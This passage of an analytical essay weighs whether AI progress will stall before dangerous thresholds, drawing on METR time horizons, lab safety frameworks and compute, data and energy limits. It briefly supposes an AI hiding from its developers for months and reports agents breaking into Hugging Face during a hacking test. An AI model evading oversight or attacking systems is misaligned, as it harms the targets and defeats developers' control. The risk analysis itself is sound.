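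If he is right, whether a given danger can still arise depends on which abilities it requires. Finding flaws in software is much like the programming tasks at which language models improve fastest, so a ceiling on their understanding of the physical world offers little protection there. Replacing human AI researchers might require more of what the critics say is missing. Second Thoughts doubted in 2024 that AI could take the lead in improving itself without several further breakthroughs, because that would take creativity, insight and broad competence.

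The same essay describes an imaginary robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems likely to win every other event too, but it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate. We may be overlooking similar gaps in AI because nobody yet asks it to do the tasks that would expose them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do everything people do, but a weaker reason to expect safety, because an AI with such gaps could still outperform everyone at some tasks, as the robot does at climbing.

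Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagree about how much a partial ability to learn on the job would matter. One supposes that AI can learn this way but needs 100 times as much repetition as the fastest human learners, and expects the crisis to come well before AI catches up. Another replies that such a system would be useless, because you would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times and correct a mistake 200 times before it changed. That seems right for a single assistant in a single office, but a company that runs thousands of copies might be able to pool their experience, so each copy would need only a small share of the repetitions. AI's ability to learn could therefore become dangerous long before it matches a person's.

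### Whether a successor would come in time

Byrnes thinks language models have a ceiling, but he still expects a different method to produce dangerous AI. The human brain shows that some algorithm can do what language models can't, and he thinks people will eventually run something like it on computer chips. He expects reinforcement learning to be much more central to such a system than it is to a language model. He thinks relying more on reinforcement learning generally makes AI less safe, so he is slightly more worried than he would be if language models were enough.

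Byrnes doesn't claim to know when this will happen. He thinks 10 or 20 years is long enough for researchers to invent a technique, refine it and scale it up, so people who expect language models to fall short can't be confident that dangerous AI is at least two decades away.

Many of the critics are trying to shorten the wait by developing new methods. Transformer describes researchers who have left the leading AI companies to build alternatives, including world models and systems that learn by reinforcement alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". These people have staked their careers on the belief that language models aren't enough and that somebody can find an alternative that is.

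Alexander puts numbers on the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach, and asks how big the change has to be. He then applies Lindy's law to the time since the last discovery of that size. By the formula behind the law, there is a 25% chance that the next one arrives within a third of that time:

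| The missing discovery is as big as | Years since then, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Training chatbots on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

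Alexander gives the 25% figures for deep learning and the transformer, and the other rows follow from the same rule. He points out that people who think language models will suffice expect human-level AI in about three to five years. The rule gives a 47% chance that the next ten years will bring no discovery as big as the transformer.

He also thinks a successor would spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. Byrnes goes further and thinks that with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale, or much less, would be plenty.

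However, the estimate assumes that a discovery as big as the transformer would supply the missing ability, and it might not. If only half of such discoveries would, the chance of gaining that ability within three years drops from 25% to about 13%. If the critics are right that several things are missing, the chance of gaining them all is lower still.

Alexander's list also contains nothing between 1967 and 2010, which shows how long the wait can be. He replies that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI will soon add to their efforts, which should make up for ideas getting harder to find. Byrnes is less sure that effort is enough. Researchers have known for decades that people plan at several levels at once, from the broad goal down to the next movement. They have tried to build this into AI, but nobody has got it to work well.

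The most specific reply to Alexander concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. Drawing on Byrnes, commenters on Astral Codex Ten argue that a system trained to imitate text can't become a true continual learner through further training, and would have to learn in a different way from the start. If so, companies couldn't just add the ability to their present models. Another commenter suspects that the obstacle is mostly economic. A company that trains a new model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning, especially if every customer would then need a separate copy and have to start again after each upgrade.

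That commenter expects companies to find continual learning a much more attractive target if scaling starts to fail. If so, a stall in language models would lead companies to put their money and computers into finding a successor. They may not have to start from nothing. According to Second Thoughts, rumours of the training approach behind o1 circulated under code names such as "Q*" and "Strawberry" long before OpenAI released the model. Anyone who predicts that no successor will arrive in time therefore has to allow for methods that companies have found but not announced.

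## The view that benchmark gains overstate how near the danger is

Some sceptics expect AI to keep improving on tests but doubt that the danger is as near as the scores suggest. Most tests consist of tasks that a computer can mark. The tasks an AI would have to do to cause great harm may be less clearly defined, take longer and leave less room for error. Scores could then keep rising while the ability to do those tasks improves slowly or not at all.

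### Horizons on real work

In November 2026, the technology writer Naam estimated this gap by comparing two 80% time horizons, each the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The first is the METR horizon he estimates from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second is the horizon for a company's own research work. Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the research horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

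He estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading AI systems on 1 September 2026, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 177 times Google's. The real-work horizons must then be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 use benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours.

OpenAI published its data on 18 November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the coding agents that its researchers use. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task with tools, such as a code editor.)

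| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent succeeds if it completes the task without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains. Both the task lengths and the success rates are OpenAI's estimates.

These rates cover tasks of two hours or more, so checking Naam's 12 minutes takes some extrapolation. METR's formula has two unknowns, h and β, and two success rates are enough to find both. If the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first group and 5.7 hours in the second, the formula gives:

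| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6x |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI is plausible. The slow growth at 80% also fits his claim that real work lags further behind the forecasts every month.

But at a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's own tasks. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. So whether AI is progressing slowly at real work depends on the success rate the work requires. The calculation is rough, because the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

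Naam takes Google's figure from the Gemini 4 Argon model card (a summary of the model's design and test results). Google updated the card on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The 9-minute horizon depends on Naam's reading of the card, and it can be compared with OpenAI's only if both companies count tasks and successes in the same way.

### What counts as a failure

Success rates on real work depend on which tasks people give the AI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what its researchers choose to delegate. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers may start giving an agent harder tasks once it masters one kind, which lowers its success rate. Cotra describes a similar problem with measuring the share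 of live software issues that AI solves. Once AI can solve one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, and only the issues it can't solve remain.

Some real tasks may also be impossible, or so badly specified that no agent could finish them without asking a question. This is one of the objections Naam answers. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks are like this, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. That accounts for about one of the roughly five doublings in the 33-fold gap. If 30% are like this, the horizon would be nearly 80 minutes, which still leaves most of the gap.

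The mixture of tasks also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. Because even the best of these categories is just under 80%, an 80% horizon for the whole mixture is bound to be short.

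Another part of the gap arises because METR compares AI with a person who has little background on the task, such as a new employee or an outside contractor. If an experienced researcher needs two hours for a job that would take a newcomer ten, an AI that matches the newcomer has a ten-hour horizon on METR's scale but a two-hour horizon when measured against the researcher. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work.

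All this makes the size of the gap uncertain, but the gap is probably still large. If it stays at 33-fold, it will delay the danger but not prevent it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each, or just under three years at seven months each. Naam's comparison implies a plateau only if the gap keeps widening as fast as the benchmark horizons grow. OpenAI's 80% figures are consistent with that, but its 50% figures are not.

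### How realistic METR's tasks are

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further than Naam and argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, thinks the chart is the one indicator a busy policymaker should follow.

Much of Witkin's case comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task. No task involves competing or cooperating with other agents, very few punish a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them. METR also scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model in its 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

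That is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the chart as a forecast about jobs. It is weaker as evidence for a plateau, because a low score in 2025 doesn't show that scores will stop rising. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that success rates were lower on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

Witkin also objects to how METR measured human times. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the original set, METR used 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly.

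The bonuses reduce the temptation to work slowly for more hourly pay. The person who finished a task fastest earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time for the task. For a task that takes four hours on average, at $75 an hour, the bonus is $300. Someone who dawdled for an hour would gain $75 but risk losing the $300 bonus.

Even if people did work too slowly, the effect on the trend might be small. If everyone took twice as long as necessary on every task, all of METR's horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The error would exaggerate growth only if it were larger on longer tasks. METR has found some signs of this among its longest tasks.

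Witkin's third complaint is that about a third of these tasks have solutions published online, so models may have memorised them. This casts more doubt on the length of the measured horizons than on their growth. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than half.

METR's tests could also understate what AI can do. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, the software that Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming with their models. It argues that this software accounts for much of the improvement that programmers noticed during 2025.

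### Reliability and judgment

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks that reliability is a separate problem from capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion with Cotra, he says that AI agents work well for some purposes and badly for others because their errors do more harm in some tasks. An AI system that writes a research report can be useful despite a few mistakes, because the reader can check it, but one that books flights or buys goods can lose its user's money.

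He expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks in real organisations. This takes time, and people may not want an unreliable system to practise on them. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could solve the problem without new ideas.

Cotra replies that AI might learn mostly from games, code and simulations, then carry its skills over to messier work. Narayanan agrees that this would count against his view, as would an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if it was slow and expensive. The ARC-AGI results give his view some support, since skill at one set of puzzles barely helped AI with the next.

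OpenAI's researchers already have access to a lot of slow and expensive AI. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. This fits Narayanan's view, although the researchers may have spread this use over many tasks instead of using more on each.

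More computing power can make AI agents more reliable when a computer or a person can easily check the result. For example, a company can run ten copies of an agent and keep the answer that passes the test. This doesn't work when nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. TechRadar notes that work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain serious mistakes.

METR included tasks of this harder kind in its November 2026 update. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

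The results show that METR's software tasks are a poor guide to judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a similar warning from METR about the benchmark index behind its estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. METR says the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

But a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model that was better at predicting text, it began getting answers to long-standing questions, one after another. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance how good at prediction a model would have to be for such abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity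 to appear. He expects further abilities to emerge, doesn't know what they will be, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does ordinary work, but they can also give little warning of a new ability.

### Which thresholds AI has reached

Whether the gap between tests and real work offers any protection depends on the danger. AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they worry about. Each threshold in a framework corresponds to a kind of harm that a model could help cause, and the company commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches that threshold.

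OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it could greatly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could create new routes. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

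Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The first is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The second concerns new weapons that could do far more damage.

| Threshold | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra here in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, first chemical and biological level | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) as having reached it |
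| Anthropic, second chemical and biological level | Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached it |
| Anthropic, AI doubles the pace of research | Cotra judged in November 2026 that Anthropic had crossed it |

Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, could change these entries.

The companies make most of these judgments about their own products, and a company may treat a model as having reached a level because it can't rule it out. Still, the change in cybersecurity has been fast. In April 2025, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini didn't reach even the High level in any category. Seventeen months later, it placed Astra at Critical. The following month, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person half a day.

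### When an unreliable system is dangerous enough

A system that fails more often than it works can still be enough for an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated network attack with 32 steps. When AI first completed the whole attack, it did so in 3 of 10 runs, and in a later test it succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the improvement might be partly luck, but both tests show that AI can sometimes complete a long attack.

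As with METR's longer tasks, a small gain on each step can produce a change like this. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, AI's success rate on each would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 30% and n = 10, this gives 97%. The table compares it with dangers that need a single success on the first try, or an unbroken run of ten:

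| Success per attempt | Only one attempt possible | At least one success in ten | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | 80% | more than 99.9% | 11% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The third column covers a criminal who tries many companies and doesn't care which one he breaks into. The second covers someone who attacks one well-guarded target and will be locked out after the first failure. The fourth covers an AI that has to hide from its developers for months, when any mistake would expose it. The reliability gap that Naam and Narayanan describe offers much more protection in this last case.

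Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an AI always fails against half of all targets and succeeds 60% of the time against the rest. Its average success rate is still 30%, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen target give only a 50% chance of at least one success. If the attacker tries ten different randomly chosen targets instead, the chance goes back up to 97%.

Narayanan also thinks the usual argument for the attacker's advantage is too simple, because defenders can scan their own systems automatically and put several barriers in the way. An attack that has a 30% chance of getting through each of three independent barriers succeeds only 2.7% of the time, though the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 24%. He would accept that a dangerous level exists if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI improved, but in 2025 he saw no evidence of this in any field.

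AI can attempt attacks on a very large scale. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. The agents broke in. The incident shows that AI agents can do harm outside a simulation before they are reliable at ordinary work, though one incident doesn't settle whether attackers have the advantage.

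Speeding up AI research doesn't require highly reliable AI either, because researchers can check its results and discard the failures. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research speeds up mainly because AI assists people, not because it works alone.

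### Whether AI helps people make weapons

With biological weapons, an AI's benchmark score matters less than what a person can do with its help. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a trial in which AI successfully talked high-school students through making smallpox. He said he could support some kind of pause if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. But he doubted that a lack of advice is what holds attackers back.

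Researchers have since run a much safer trial of this kind, randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory biology tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. This supports Narayanan's doubt and is a good example of high test scores failing to turn into practical ability.

The trial is weak evidence of safety, though. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI nearly tripling a novice's chances or cutting them by three-quarters. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could make better use of advice, or about models released since. Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its first level is therefore compatible with the trial.

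Repeated attempts help a novice running experiments less than they help a hacker. A hacker usually knows at once whether a network break-in has worked, and can try again within minutes. A failed experiment can take weeks and use up scarce materials, and the novice may not be able to tell what went wrong.

A plateau claim therefore has to be judged one threshold at a time. A plateau starting today would come too late to keep AI below OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, though it could still limit how much worse the attacks get. It would also come too late for Anthropic's first chemical and biological level, if Anthropic's caution is justified, and for its research threshold, if Cotra is right. It could still keep AI below Anthropic's second level, or stop it from running a research laboratory on its own. Evidence of AI's poor judgment and unreliable work strongly supports the sceptics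 about the laboratory, as long as those weaknesses last.

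## Whether compute, data or research effort will run short in time

AI has not yet reached some of the most dangerous thresholds, so a shortage of something it depends on could still keep it below them. Companies have been rapidly increasing the money, electricity, chips, data and research effort they put into AI, and they can't do so for ever. But a shortage will keep AI below a threshold only if it comes before AI gets there and companies can't work around it.

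### Money

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested about $410 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. In spring 2026 they planned to invest about $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That is 77% more, and the table shows what would happen if the total kept growing at that rate:

| Year | Investment by the four companies | Share of today's world economy (about $120 trillion) |
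|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 6% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 19% |
| 2035 | $124 trillion | 103% |

Nobody will spend the whole world's output on data centres, so this growth has to end before 2035. It will probably end years earlier, since even the 2030 figure is more than a fifth of current US GDP.

This is a very good reason to expect a slowdown eventually, but the slowdown may come too late to matter. If time horizons double every four months, AI needs just over a year to get from a horizon of 16 hours to one of a working month. Investment could grow by another 77% in that time and still be only about 1% of the world economy.

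Investors could lose patience long before the world runs out of money, though revenue growth has so far given them some reason not to. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. That is faster than the four companies plan to increase their investment, though from a much lower base. Revenue can't triple every year for long either, because five more years at that pace would take OpenAI's to almost $5 trillion.

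If investment stayed flat, the supply of computing power would still increase. If the four companies follow their 2026 plans, they will have invested about $1,135 billion over two years. Another $725 billion in 2027 would add 64% to that total, and the same amount in 2028 would add 39% to the new total. The number of chips would stop growing only when companies were buying new chips just to replace old ones, and even then computing power would increase because the new chips would be faster.

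The financial figures suggest that compute can't keep growing as fast as it has. If investment grows 1.77x a year and each dollar buys 1.4x as much computing power as the year before, the compute that companies can buy grows about 2.5x a year, half the 5x in the earlier worked example. A company can increase the compute for its largest training run faster than this by giving that run a larger share of its chips, but only until that run uses all of them.

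Kwa's forecast already assumes compute growth of about this rate, 2.6x a year until 2029. In the worked example, a drop in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year would lengthen the wait for a working-month horizon from 13.5 months to about 18 if algorithms kept improving at their old pace, or to about 24 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion.

Toby Ord, who wrote the analysis of Lindy's law, said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning gave companies a cheap gain that they can't repeat. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can do ten times as much of it by spending only 9% more overall. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large.

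The post *METR Time Horizons* relies on the same mechanism to forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The argument gives good reason to expect that one source of fast progress will get expensive, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. It also assumes that companies won't find another cheap source, although they found one before when they turned to reinforcement learning.

### Electricity, chips and memory

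*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, concluded that companies could probably keep enlarging their training runs at the usual pace until the end of the decade. It estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, would be feasible by 2030.

The study considered electricity, chip production, data, and the delays when a huge number of chips exchange results. Electricity was the tightest limit. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a single data-centre campus might get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that companies could use more power by spreading a training run over several sites.

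Electricity hasn't held companies back much so far. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. That nearly reaches the low end of the range for 2030, more than three years early.

The study was less useful as a guide to capabilities because it was about the size of training runs. Much of the progress since then has come from models that reason at length. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Someone who correctly forecast in 2024 how much electricity would be available could still have badly underestimated AI in 2026.

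Electricity could become a serious limit at about the same time as money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the four companies' planned investment for 2026 would pay for at most 14 or 15 gigawatts. The $7.1 trillion in the table for 2030 would pay for about 140 gigawatts in a single year, which is more than a quarter of average US electricity use.

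Building power stations and transmission lines at that rate is hard to imagine. Companies can install their own gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, or build in countries with spare power. These measures should help a company that needs another gigawatt or two, but nobody has shown that they could supply a hundred gigawatts a year.

Chip production is still growing quickly. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, which Fortune reported was about double the figure a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from higher prices rather than more chips.

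AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. A sudden shortage of memory is therefore more likely than one of electricity. But it would probably cause only a temporary slowdown, because high prices give all three companies a reason to build new factories, each of which takes about two or three years to build.

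### Data

Language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the possibility of training on the same text several times. They expected companies to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

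The date doesn't depend much on the size of the stock. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimate. If training sets grow 2.5x a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027. Villalobos and colleagues thought the stock could be as large as 1,000 trillion tokens, but that would postpone the date by only about 16 months.

We are now inside their range of dates, and the AI100 panel agrees that new high-quality data is running short. Yet METR's results show no sign of a stall. One reason is that reinforcement learning lets a company produce its own training material. The company needs problems and a way to mark the model's attempts, but not human-written solutions.

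Machine-generated training data works best where answers are easy to check accurately. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in such fields, including formal mathematics and parts of programming, because machines can generate as much training data as they need. He doubts that these gains will carry over to everything else, and notes that even the most powerful models need far more data than people do.

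Companies can also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another AI system has written. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation learns from the unfiltered output of the last, because rare cases gradually disappear from the data. Companies can reduce the problem by discarding bad output and keeping human text in the mixture, but they still need a way to tell which output is bad.

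Better algorithms also ease a shortage of data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data. If that is right, a shortage of text may never hold back a company whose algorithms keep improving. The paper also cites economists who think data could become a bottleneck.

A shortage of data would affect some abilities much more than others. A company can generate a million programming problems and mark them overnight, but it can't generate a million six-month research projects and find out which were worth doing. A data shortage is therefore a reasonable argument that AI judgment will plateau, but a weak argument that cybersecurity skills will, because it is usually clear at once whether an attack has worked.

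### Algorithms

If compute and data run short, companies will depend more on better algorithms. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from almost none to 60x a year.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models need to predict text to a given standard halves about every eight months, an improvement of roughly 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure of about 2.5x a year, based on the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Another published estimate is 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Aaron Scher's estimate, from late 2025, is between 16x and 60x.

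The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some track how well a model predicts text, which misses much of the effect of later training, such as reinforcement learning. Later training can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting the next word of a web page. Estimates that use test scores include these gains, so they tend to be higher.

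Scher also measures catch-up, or how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than leading, since a company can train a small model on the answers of a larger one and copy methods it knows will work. The cost of matching last year's best performance may therefore fall 60x in a year even if the leading companies' own methods improve far less.

Some algorithmic improvements help only very large models. An experimenter who tests one on a small model may find almost no gain and conclude that algorithms are barely improving. If much algorithmic progress is of this kind, it will also slow when companies can no longer afford larger training runs, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report*.

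The range from 3x to 60x matters less than one might expect. We already know roughly how fast horizons have grown, so a higher estimate for algorithms means that each gain in efficiency must have lengthened horizons by less. Suppose that compute has grown 5x a year and algorithms have improved by a factor of A. The share of progress that came from algorithms is then

log A / (log A + log 5)

If compute stopped growing altogether and algorithms kept their old pace, progress would continue at that share of its former speed. The wait for a working-month horizon, which was 13.5 months in the worked example, would become:

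| Yearly gain from algorithms | Their share of past progress | Time from 16 to 167 hours with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | none | never |
| 2.5x | 37% | 37 months |
| 3x | 41% | 33 months |
| 6x | 53% | 26 months |
| 16x | 63% | 21 months |
| 60x | 72% | 19 months |

Only the first row supports a plateau, and it applies only if algorithms have not improved at all. The other rows may be too optimistic, because researchers with no additional compute would find it harder to test new ideas. How much harder depends on whether AI can make up for the missing experiments.

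### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on that question comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal test scores and records of staffing and training compute.

METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

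METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop this progress. According to its summary, which Zvi reproduces, it found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next 12 months. This is direct evidence against a plateau by late 2027. Three more doublings at four months each would take a 16-hour horizon to 128 hours, which is most of a working month.

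METR adds, however, that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and says "we are not confident in our current assessment". Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so readers cannot check it. The finding also covers only Anthropic, so a memory shortage that hurt its rivals, for example, might not appear in the data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible worry, but the redactions also mean that the public has to take the most important part of the evidence on trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating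 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of it.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain even on the evidence METR could publish. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they did.

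Ord gets 1.4x in a different way, by treating the jump at Claude Mythos as an exception, which makes the rest of the line less steep. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which would normally produce a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion and are just the part that Anthropic let it publish. Anthropic seems to accept the broad conclusion. 80,000 Hours reports that the company says in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

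### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff say that the newest internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treats these polls as very weak evidence. In a survey it published in May, people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

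Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result instead. She did not take part in METR's study or see the unredacted version. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
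2. Algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to increase by the square of that figure, 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for months, AI's help has to keep growing, and by now it may amount to about 10x.

The answer is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but it assumes that AI's help is the only thing that changed. The economist Karthik Tadepalli questions this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has every reason to give them more computers. He uses a formula in which progress in software depends on labour L and research compute E:

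progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

Labour has to rise 7.4-fold to triple progress on its own, but only 4.2-fold if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli concludes that allowing for extra research compute lowers AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to less than half.

METR is confident about training compute, but Tadepalli is writing about compute for experiments, so METR's confidence doesn't settle whether he is right. If he is, AI would still speed up research, but the speed-up would depend more on things that a shortage of money or electricity could limit. AI would then be less able to keep progress going on its own if companies stopped buying chips.

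Davidson, whose earlier model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, draws a more limited conclusion from METR's study. He thinks the study rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. A shortage of compute for experiments could still start to matter a little later, which he has always considered the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. He also points out that people who doubt AI's role have to explain the faster progress another way. If a modest increase in effort produced it, research must be easier than they thought.

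### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

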